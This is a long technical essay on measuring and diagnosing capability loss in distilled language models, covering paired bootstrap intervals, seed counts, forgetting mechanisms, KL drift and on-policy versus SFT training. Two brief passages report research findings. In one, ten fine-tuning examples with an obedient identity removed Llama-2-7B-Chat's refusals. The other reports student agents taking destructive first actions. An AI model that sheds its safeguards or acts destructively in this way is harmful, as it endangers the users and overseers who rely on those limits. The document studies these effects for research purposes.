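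The unpaired 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −9.4 to +2.0 points and includes zero, but the paired interval, from −6.6 to −0.8, does not. Pairing halves the error because most prompts are easy for both models or hard for both, and the benchmark's mix of easy and hard prompts no longer affects the comparison. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can, especially when random variation in the models' answers is the larger source of noise and researchers average it out.

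Even so, a moderate loss on IFEval can go undetected. A drop must be about 4.1 points, or 2.8 times the standard error, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A real drop of 3 points would be missed about half the time.

"No significant drop" is therefore weak evidence of retention. A student model whose score fell by 0.5 points, with the same paired error, would have an interval from −3.4 to +2.4, which includes a 3-point loss. To claim retention, researchers should decide beforehand the largest loss they would tolerate, then show that the interval excludes any larger loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance.

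### The paired bootstrap, clusters and several benchmarks

The paired bootstrap reaches much the same interval by simulation. For the IFEval example, a program would:

1. draw 541 prompts at random from the 541, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. look up both models' results on each prompt drawn and calculate the difference in their scores;
3. repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

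Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula is enough. It is more useful for a score with no simple formula.

Both methods go wrong if they treat related items as independent. In IFEval's instruction-level score, two constraints in the same prompt share an answer, and an answer that stops too early may fail both. The remedy is to draw whole prompts with all their constraints and, for IFEval++, to draw each original prompt together with its ten versions.

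Ignoring such clusters can make the standard error much too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's data, its standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates paired and clustered intervals from the output of common evaluation programs.

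For the average drop over M unrelated benchmarks, the errors combine as follows:

standard error of the average drop = (1/M) × √(sum of the squared standard errors)

A small benchmark can dominate this sum. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) averages five benchmarks with 25,606 items in total, but two of them, IFEval and the coding test HumanEval, supply only 705 of those items and make up two fifths of the average. If HumanEval's paired error is 2.5 points, HumanEval alone adds 0.5 points of error to the five-benchmark mean.

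Testing many benchmarks also produces false alarms. With nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level, a student that had lost nothing would show at least one statistically significant change 37 per cent of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.6 per cent here. The same problem arises when a paper ranks many methods on one benchmark. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

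### Why seeds matter more out of distribution

One student model's answers cannot show how a second student would have turned out. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the variation between runs by training BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and pre-trained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifying layer.

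All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples like those in training. McCoy and colleagues then gave them pairs of sentences that share all their words but don't follow from each other. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 17 points.

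This probably happened because the training data didn't determine how the model should handle these sentences. A model that only checks whether the words overlap does nearly as well on the training task as one that attends to who did what, so small random differences in training decide which habit it acquires. On another unfamiliar construction, swapped passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers", every model scored between 0 and 4 per cent, so the seed made little difference. Seeds matter most where the training examples don't determine how the model should behave, which is often the case on the variants that researchers use to test transfer.

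If two groups each trained three of these models using the same method, the difference between their average scores on the swapped sentences would have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

A distilled chat model is less fragile than this, since it starts with working abilities and needs no new classifying layer. But seeds still mattered for the Greek models, at a much larger scale. In all three runs, the models did what the training was meant to teach, and the typical written reasoning was entirely in Greek. Its median length varied only from 132 to 152 words. However, the models omitted the final answer line that the prompt had asked for in 10, 41 and 3 per cent of cases, and the run that omitted it most often was also the one that scored 68.7.

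Following a requested format is close to what IFEval measures, so IFEval scores may be equally sensitive to the seed. But the Greek questions were fairly close to the training material, so large seed effects aren't limited to tests far from it.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the error from their limited set of questions at plus or minus 3.4 points. If that is a 95 per cent margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, while the standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points. An error bar based only on the questions would leave out the larger source of variation.

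### How many seeds a claim needs

Before they ran the three seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks explaining differences between training recipes that turned out to be smaller than the gap between two seeds. They then calculated how many runs they would have needed for each recipe:

n = 2 × [ (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 1.28 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With σ at 4.4 points:

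for 6.3 points, their largest effect: 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 6.3)² = 10.2, so 11 seeds

for 3.2 points: 2 × (3.24 × 4.4 / 3.2)² = 39.7, so 40 seeds

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. For a standard deviation of 5 points, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, puts the number of seeds per method at 16 for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. These figures correspond to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The guide stresses that the standard deviation in this calculation should include only variation between independent training runs, not variation between prompts.

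The formula includes a factor of 2 because both methods' scores vary between runs. In a before-and-after comparison, the starting model is a single fixed set of weights, so the factor drops out and the two effects above would need 6 and 20 runs of the student. The true requirement is a little higher because the critical value of t exceeds 1.96 with so few runs.

All of these numbers depend on σ, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their σ. Putting those limits into the formula gives 3 and 406 seeds instead of 11. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which estimated σ for speech models from six runs, treats its results as accurate only to an order of magnitude and takes a requirement of 94 seeds to mean "more than anyone will train". Researchers also can't safely take σ from someone else's experiment because,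 as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, it depends on the model, the tasks and the test set-up together.

Few groups can afford 40 runs. A cheaper option is to look for an effect that recurs across many different training runs. The only accuracy effect that Kirouane and Petrocheilos still trust is a 6.9-point difference between two types of recipe, which they estimated from 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

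Another option is to change several things at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues, who found that varying many random factors together and averaging the results came close to the result of the full procedure with about 1/51 of the computation. In context distillation, each run could have its own seed, page of advice and sample of training questions. The spread across runs would then include variation from all three, but it would not show which contributed most.

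### Combining seeds and prompts

A claim about a training method should hold for new seeds and new prompts. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) extended the bootstrap to cover both. Each round randomly draws training runs with replacement, separately draws test items, and averages the results of those runs on those items. If two methods start from the same set of pre-trained models, the same draw is used for both to keep the comparison paired.

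They tried it on two ways of training BERT to rely less on gender stereotypes about jobs, with 25 runs of each and a test that covered 60 occupations. One method appeared to leave less bias than the other. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Accounting only for variation between seeds would have made weak evidence look like a clear difference.

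Bootstrapping over seeds needs a fair number of runs. With three runs, the chance that all three draws pick the lowest-scoring one is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent, and the chance that they all pick the highest is the same. Both chances exceed 2.5 per cent, so a 95 per cent interval from a bootstrap over seeds alone would be the range of the three scores, which is 68.7 to 76.4 for the Greek models. The t interval is wider, from 62.9 to 84.7. With only a handful of runs, it is better to report a t interval over seeds alongside a bootstrap interval over prompts.

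### What recent distillation papers report

Piskorz and colleagues trained three students for every combination of settings. Their error bars show the standard error over the three, on both the target task and the held-out benchmarks, and so cover variation from the training seed. A 95 per cent interval would be 4.3 times as long, so two results whose bars don't overlap may still be compatible.

Davion and Rui trained 27 students, one for each combination of three datasets and nine kinds of context, using one seed each. They give 95 per cent paired bootstrap intervals from 10,000 draws and state that these cover only uncertainty from the choice of test items. A difference between two contexts could therefore be real for those two students and still disappear with new seeds.

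Dang and colleagues used three training seeds and five evaluation seeds on 100 tasks, which makes 1,500 trials for each type of student. They calculated intervals by bootstrapping over whole tasks, but their plots show the standard deviation between training seeds, because that variation was much larger. If all 1,500 trials were independent, the student's 35.5 per cent rate of destructive first actions would have a margin of about 2.4 points. A t interval based on the three training seeds, whose rates ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent, extends 64 points either side and so includes impossible negative rates. The size of the effect is therefore essentially unknown. The evidence that there is an effect is stronger, because all three students had rates well above the starting model's.

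*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports its main results without error bars and puts the paired bootstrap and the variation between seeds in appendices. The results average 32 answers to each question, which removes most of the random variation between answers. But two of the four benchmarks in the main table have only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two in those columns are hard to interpret without the appendices.

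Others, such as Wang and colleagues, report no repeats of their main runs. This habit is older than distillation. Zhou, Savova and Wang cite a 2022 survey of 85 language-processing papers, in which more than half used random seeds in a risky way and 24 used a single fixed seed.

NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines* (2022) accepted the amount of computation required as a reason to leave out error bars. The conference's 2024 wording, which Ben Recht's *Standard Error of What Now* (2025) quotes, asks authors to state what varied, how they calculated the bars and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh warn that papers are sometimes unclear about which of the two they report.

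### A reporting template

A useful report gives the individual results and one interval for each source of variation, and states what did not vary. Researchers should also fix the number of seeds in advance. Motulsky simulated experiments with no real effect, adding data whenever the result was not significant. After two such additions, 13 per cent of the experiments had reached significance, instead of the expected 5 per cent.

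The table continues the invented IFEval example, with two more training seeds:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Test and type of score | IFEval, prompt-level strict, 541 prompts |
| Answers per prompt and decoding | One, always the most probable token |
| Starting model | 66.9% |
| Student, every training seed | 63.2%, 64.9%, 61.6% |
| Mean change | −3.7 points |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 1.7 points |
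| 95% interval over seeds (t, n = 3) | −7.8 to +0.4 points |
| 95% interval over prompts (paired bootstrap, seeds averaged) | −6.2 to −1.2 points |
| What the seed changed | Data order and adapter initialisation |
| What did not vary | One page of advice, one set of training questions |
| Decided in advance | Three seeds, the final checkpoint, a tolerated loss of 2 points |

The interval over prompts excludes zero, so these three students follow IFEval-style instructions less reliably than the starting model. The interval over seeds just includes zero, so it is less certain that the training recipe lowers the score on average. The researchers can't claim retention, because neither interval lies wholly above −2 points. They also can't extend these results to context distillation in general, because they distilled only one page of advice.

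## Finding out why the held-out score fell

If a fair comparison shows a real drop on IFEval, the student may have lost the ability that the test measures. Or it may still have the ability but fail to use it when a prompt calls for it, perhaps because it now answers every prompt in the format of the trained task. It may also have copied a weakness from its teacher, or training may have moved it so far from the starting model that many things changed at once. A lost ability needs new training, but a better prompt can bring back one that the student has stopped using.

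### The company-documents experiment

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions. It started from Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, and fine-tuned it on the documents. This damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and the company tried several ways of preventing the damage and one way of repairing it. In some runs it mixed in chat data, which paired prompts from Tülu 3, a broad public collection, with Qwen3-8B's own answers.

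The company then took the model trained on 70 per cent documents and 30 per cent chat data and ran on-policy distillation on the Tülu 3 prompts. The teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, and this stage used no company documents. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
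| The same model after distillation from Qwen3-8B | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed training. The score on the documents also rose, perhaps because a model that follows questions better can use more of what it has learned to answer them.

The distillation in the table started from the model at 79, not the one at 45, and raised the score to 83. Thinking Machines reports no attempt to repair the model at 45, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 40-point loss is as easy to reverse as a smaller one. The four-point recovery is small for a test of this size. If these are prompt-level scores on 541 prompts, the unpaired 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from about −0.7 to 8.7 points, though a paired one would be narrower.

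Attempts to prevent the fall were less successful. No mixture kept the IFEval score at 85, and even training on the chat data alone lowered it. In every mixture the score fell during training, then levelled off and rose a little as the learning rate declined towards zero, but it never returned to its starting value. Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. The LoRA model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

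The company then ran a simpler test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. It sampled the model's answers to Tülu 3 prompts and trained the same model on them with SFT. Because the answers came from the model's own probabilities, training on them should not change the model on average. Yet its IFEval score fell at every learning rate high enough to be practical.

Thinking Machines suggests the cause is chance variation between batches. Any batch contains slightly too many of some tokens and too few of others, so each training step changes the model a little. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would write, and training on them becomes off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays fixed, so the student keeps training towards the same target.

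The Qwen3-32B score fell without a new task, an unfamiliar answer format or a weaker teacher, so none of these explains the drop. Researchers can run the same control with their own learning rate and number of steps to see how much of a small drop occurs without these causes.

### A lost ability or an unused one

A model's answer depends on which task it takes the prompt to be setting and on how well it does that task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the two in a formula. For a finite list of possible tasks it reads:

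P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, task) · P(task | prompt)

Imagine an IFEval prompt that asks for a letter of at least 300 words. The starting model treats it as letter-writing 95 per cent of the time and then passes 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it treats the prompt as a quick question and passes 20 per cent of the time. Here are its chance of passing and two ways in which training could lower it:

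before training: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.87

the model misjudges the task half the time: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.55

the model writes worse letters: 0.95 × 0.57 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.55

The benchmark score is the same in the last two cases, but the model has lost its skill at writing letters in only one of them.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that much forgetting is a misjudgement of this kind. Jiang and colleagues call this the task inference hypothesis. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) note in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that the 2024 work found that a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost. An easy test, then, is to reword the failed prompts so that they name the task more clearly or look less like the training data. If the score recovers, the model still had the ability, because a new prompt doesn't change the weights. The starting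 model should get the reworded prompts too, since a clearer prompt may help any model.

The ability may still be intact even if rewording the prompt doesn't restore the score. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a series of classification tasks and tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Its score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without worked examples in the prompt. Five examples should have made the task clearer, but with them the score fell from 59.0 to 24.2, about what guessing would give.

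They therefore also intervened inside the model. They found the ten attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that most influence whether the model picks up a task from examples. The sum of these heads' average outputs is a "function vector" for the task. When they added the starting model's HellaSwag vector to a fine-tuned model's internal activity, its score rose by an average of 7.3 points in one set of tests. In another, subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

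The subtraction is the better evidence, because it gives the model no information about HellaSwag. It suggests that the newly trained task was interfering with an ability the model still had. The reported gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried each intervention at five layers and reported the best result.

### What recovery after retraining proves

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to mean a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

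They then retrained copies of the model from different points in training for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested each copy on the other half. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 per cent, and one from the end of training scored 96 per cent. The retraining questions contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts, and the retraining could only have restored its ability to answer this kind of question.

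Another of their results is less conclusive because it lacks such a split. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After they trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99 per cent. Much of the original safety training may have survived, but the ten refusals might also have taught the model to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Adding harmless requests about dangerous-sounding subjects to the test would help to distinguish between these explanations.

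Thinking Machines' recovery has a similar weakness. The teacher corrected the student on general chat and instruction-following prompts, so the student could have relearned what it had lost. The speed of the recovery doesn't settle whether it did, because on-policy distillation can also pass on new training very quickly. In another experiment in the same article, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no instruction training, on maths with 70 steps of reinforcement learning. It then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model, which matched the teacher in under ten steps.

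A stronger test would include a control model that never had the ability. The control for the company's assistant could be Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on the same documents and then distilled from the same teacher. If the control needed far more steps to reach 83 per cent on IFEval, the damaged model had probably kept something useful. If it reached that score just as fast, the recovery would show only that distillation is an efficient way to teach instruction following.

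Researchers can adapt Zheng and colleagues' split to IFEval by retraining the student on about half of the 25 constraint types and testing it on the rest. This test also needs the control, because the IFBench experiments showed that training a model on some constraints can improve its performance on others.

Palit and colleagues found a way to recover old facts without any retraining on them. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of facts it already knew collapsed, partly returned while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. They attribute the collapse to a shift shared by all the old facts, in which early training pushes the model's internal representations of them towards the new answers. This hides the old facts without erasing them. Smaller changes, different for each fact, build up more slowly and do lasting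 damage.

They tested this by subtracting the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This largely removed the collapse, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size made no difference. Subtraction can't teach the model facts, so the model must still have held the old ones. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned these, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new facts.

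Waiting for the score to return by itself is an unreliable test. When the new facts concerned real products, whose names often hint at their makers, the old facts never came back during training, but the edit restored most of them. Palit and colleagues studied factual recall in only one pretrained model, and instruction following may behave differently.

### When the loss is real

A small model can forget because it has too little spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they penalised any change in a model's predictions on text it had generated itself. A model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter could then improve its Spanish without losing English. One first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was close to its capacity, so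 it lost some English whenever its Spanish improved.

One way to recognise a capacity limit may be to repeat the distillation with a penalty strong enough to keep the held-out score steady. If the student can then no longer learn the target task, the task and the student's earlier abilities are probably competing for limited capacity. If it learns the task and keeps its score, the forgetting was avoidable. When Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a language for designing computer chips, a penalty of this kind almost entirely prevented losses on three knowledge tests.

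The near-full models had 6 million parameters, and Qwen3-8B has over a thousand times as many. A page of grid-game advice is unlikely to exhaust its capacity, so a drop is more likely to come from an unused ability or a badly chosen training setting.

### Answers in the trained format

A student can also fail because it answers other prompts in the style it learned from the trained task, as the models trained on short factual answers did on IFEval's longer requests. The clearest sign is in the failed answers, whose length, layout and opening words researchers can compare with those of the starting model's answers. They can also check whether the score fell mainly on length constraints.

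To confirm the diagnosis, evaluators can give the student the first sentence of the starting model's answer and let it continue. If the student now writes a full answer that meets the constraints, its habit of answering briefly was hiding an ability it still had. The starting model should continue from the same sentence so that both models get equal help.

A change in answer format on the target task doesn't have to spread to other tasks. Davion and Rui trained students on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles whose answers are "true", "false" or "unknown". When the teacher was given a worked solution as context, the students learned to answer in about five tokens, but their IFEval scores fell by only 2.4 to 4.3 points. A student that still wrote over 600 tokens per maths problem lost 8.3 points, so answer length on the target task was a poor guide to the loss on IFEval.

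The starting model matters too. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, two models learned facts about the same invented authors from the same kind of questions and answers. Qwen3-4B lost 9.4 points on IFEval and 19.6 on MMLU, while Llama-3-8B lost 21.7 and 3.6. The researchers tuned the settings for each model separately, and the learning rate can affect forgetting. Still, the contrast is a reason not to infer the cause from which benchmark fell. Similar training produced opposite patterns in the two models, so a large loss on IFEval and a small one on MMLU are not enough to show that short training answers were the cause.

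### The teacher's own weaknesses

If a teacher follows instructions badly, its student might learn to do the same. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, was strong at maths but scored only 42.5 on IFEval. In February 2025, Li, Cao and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on QwQ's worked solutions and, separately, on those of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*). The table shows scores, in per cent, for the students for which they trained all the weights. MGSM is a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages.

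| Model | IFEval | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.7 | 42.3 | 74.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 42.5 | 19.1 | 71.2 |
| Student of QwQ, 17,000 examples | 75.8 | 33.0 | 78.4 |
| Student of QwQ, 7,000 examples | 70.6 | 30.1 | 79.8 |
| Student of R1, 17,000 examples | 77.8 | 33.7 | 73.0 |

QwQ scored 36.2 points below the starting model on IFEval. The student trained on 17,000 of QwQ's solutions lost 2.9 points, equal to 8 per cent of that gap, and the one trained on 7,000 lost 8.1 points, or 22 per cent. LoRA students of QwQ scored 74.1 and 75.4 on IFEval. The students therefore kept most of their ability to follow instructions, while their maths and coding scores rose well above the starting model's.

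The training data probably explains why. It consisted of maths and coding problems that QwQ had solved correctly, so it contained no examples of QwQ ignoring a word limit or answering in the wrong format. A teacher's weakness is more likely to pass to a student when the training prompts bring it out. This fits the earlier result that Wang and colleagues reduced their maths students' losses on competition problems by replacing teachers that had got worse at them. The deletion experiment is an exception, because a student acquired a tendency that was not visible in the training text.

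The students' losses on MGSM may come from something the two sets of training data had in common, such as long reasoning about maths and code. QwQ's own very low score could explain why its students lost 9 to 12 points, but R1's student lost 8.6 points, almost as much as the QwQ student trained on the same number of examples. Li and colleagues do not report R1's own MGSM score, so a weakness shared by both teachers remains possible.

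The first check is to run the teacher on the held-out benchmark. If the teacher does well, the student can't have inherited the weakness from it. If the teacher does badly, researchers can train a second student on the same prompts with a different teacher. They can then take the prompts the first teacher fails and check whether the first student started failing more of them after training than the second student did. Without this comparison, an overlap between the first student's failures and its teacher's is weak evidence, because most models fail hard prompts.

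### How far the model has moved

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that drift from the starting model predicts forgetting better than the training method does. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or tool use, with different methods and settings. For each copy, they measured the average drop in score on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval, and the KL divergence from the starting model on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to the KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Researchers could therefore estimate forgetting without any data from the old tasks.

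To see more clearly what was going on, they built a small image experiment in which a network learns to tell even digits from odd ones. It answers with a digit, and any digit of the right kind counts as correct. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives probability 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. It can become perfectly accurate in more than one way:

keep the balance between "4" and "8" (0.75 and 0.25): reverse KL = log(1/0.8) = 0.22

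always answer "8": reverse KL = log(1/0.2) = 1.61

The two networks would be equally good at the new task, but one would have moved much further from where it started. In these experiments, KL divergence predicted losses on a separate set of clothing images with an R² of 0.96. The size of the weight change predicted them much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure.

Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would move the network least and trained it on those. The network forgot less this way than with any other method they tried. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they deliberately changed the amount of drift and forgetting changed with it. They say they don't know why drift on a new task damages old abilities.

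In later results, however, a larger KL divergence did not always come with more forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* compared KL divergence with the drop in other scores across several models, methods and datasets, and found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line.

In October 2026, Davion and Rui found a weaker relationship still. They trained their 27 students from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by on-policy distillation. The teacher's context was a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt or a rephrased question, and it came from either a larger model or the starting model. The rank correlation between KL per token and the change in held-out accuracy was only −0.188, where −1 would mean that students with more drift always lost more. Four of the students show why:

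| Target task and context | Target change | KL per token | Tokens per answer | KL per answer | IFEval change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, solution from larger model | +49.5 | 4.10 | 5 | 20.6 | −2.4 |
| MuSiQue, feedback from larger model | +10.9 | 0.72 | 10 | 6.5 | −5.6 |
| Big-Math, feedback from larger model | +0.2 | 0.08 | 622 | 41.2 | −8.3 |
| Big-Math, rephrasing from starting model | +0.6 | 0.02 | 601 | 7.2 | +1.3 |

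The ProofWriter student had by far the most drift per token, but its answers were so short that its total drift was modest. The student with the largest loss on IFEval drifted little per token, but its answers were very long, and it had learned almost nothing about its target task. Adding up the divergence over the whole answer gave a better correlation, −0.480. Even that measure would have missed the MuSiQue student (MuSiQue questions need several facts), which lost 5.6 points with little total drift.

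Some of the disagreement with *RL's Razor* comes from pooling different tasks. When the tasks are separated, the figures in Davion and Rui's paper give a rank correlation between KL per token and the mean drop of about 0.7 for the nine Big-Math students, 0.5 for MuSiQue and 0.2 for ProofWriter. Nine students with one seed each are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but KL per token seems more informative when answers have similar lengths. The losses were also small, at most 3.0 points on average over the five benchmarks, so noise could hide a real relationship. Finally, Davion and Rui measured reverse KL on the students' answers, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor was forward KL.

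The average also doesn't show which abilities declined most. IFEval fell by as much as 8.3 points and HumanEval by 6.1, but MMLU never moved by more than 0.21. Drift on the target task doesn't predict which ability will decline.

Drift is therefore most useful for comparing runs on the same task from the same starting model. It is less useful for explaining a particular drop in the held-out score, because a student that answers too briefly and one that has lost knowledge have both moved away from the starting model. Drift is most plausible as the cause when other explanations have failed, as in the experiment where Qwen3-32B was trained on its own answers.

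### Forgetting or overfitting to the task

A lower score on an unrelated benchmark is evidence of forgetting, meaning that the model no longer does something it used to do. By itself, it isn't evidence that the student overfitted to the target task. One of Davion and Rui's ProofWriter students, trained with feedback from the larger model, gained 38.5 points on 1,000 new puzzles and lost 5.6 on IFEval. Despite the IFEval loss, it had learned something that works on puzzles outside its training data.

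Evidence of overfitting has to come from new items or variants of the target task, as it did for Pan and colleagues' student. An unrelated benchmark can add to this evidence if the student's wrong answers resemble its training answers. For example, a student trained on a grid game that answers "right, then down" when asked for a letter has learned to produce moves regardless of the question. The same drop in score would not point to overfitting if stray commas caused it. A student that answers with moves may still play well on every board, so the researcher also needs to test it on variants of the game.

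The table lists what to try next for each pattern of results.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers stop at the length limit or the script can't read them | Test set-up | Raise the limit, check the answers by hand and score both models again |
| The score returns when the prompt names the task more clearly | Ability intact but unused | Give the starting model the same prompts |
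| The score returns after brief retraining | Ability intact, or fast relearning | Retrain on some constraint types, test on others, and add a control that never had the ability |
| Failed answers are short or look like training answers | Trained format has spread | Supply the starting model's first sentence and let both models continue |
| The teacher also scores badly | Weakness copied from the teacher | Train a student of a different teacher on the same prompts |
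| The score falls as much after training on the model's own answers | Drift | Compare runs with less drift at the same target gain |
| The student can't learn the task when a penalty protects the held-out score | Too little capacity | Repeat with a larger model |
| The target score rises on trained items but barely on new ones | Overfitting to the task | Test variants that call for the same behaviour |

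## Whether training on the student's own outputs reduces forgetting

Since 2025 several groups have used held-out scores to argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting than off-policy training. If they are right, a developer who wants to keep a model's other abilities should train the student on its own outputs, even though generating new answers throughout training takes more compute than reusing stored ones. The supporting results show large effects in several models, but most of the comparisons changed something else along with the source of the text. The main study that changed one thing at a time found almost no difference in forgetting.

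### Reinforcement learning against SFT

*Retaining by Doing* argues that training on a model's own outputs reduces forgetting, based on experiments with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three target tasks: IFEval-style instructions, MMLU questions, or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on MATH problems and two safety benchmarks.

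For SFT, the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers and the researchers kept the correct ones. For GRPO, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt and got a reward of 1 for each correct one. The table gives gain and drop in percentage points for the two larger models. REINFORCE is an older, simpler form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | Instructions: gain, drop | MMLU: gain, drop | Countdown: gain, drop |
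|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT with both models, and the other scores rose slightly. Its small drops therefore don't simply mean that the models learned less.

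SFT sometimes reduced a benchmark score to zero. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers. It won none after SFT on Countdown and 42.0 per cent after GRPO. A model that never wins has probably started to answer every request in its training format or stopped producing coherent answers. Either could happen without much loss of knowledge.

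GRPO and SFT differ in more than whether the student writes the training text, so the researchers removed GRPO's other features in turn. Dropping the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, which unlike GRPO does not score an answer against others to the same prompt, also caused little forgetting, but this is weaker evidence because REINFORCE often taught the models much less.

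Another experiment varied how recently the student had written the text. In one version of SFT, the starting model wrote all the answers once, before training. This did not prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after training on MMLU, compared with 28.9 when the 70B model wrote the answers. In the other version, the student wrote new answers before each pass through the data, which matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting. This is the paper's best evidence that the source of the text matters, because both versions use the same kind of training on the student's own correct answers.

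### Why reverse KL might spare old abilities

These results look odd in terms of KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward KL between an ideal model and the student. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty minimises the reverse KL, though this takes a step to see. Write r for the reward of an answer y and β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal model is then:

ideal(y) = start(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

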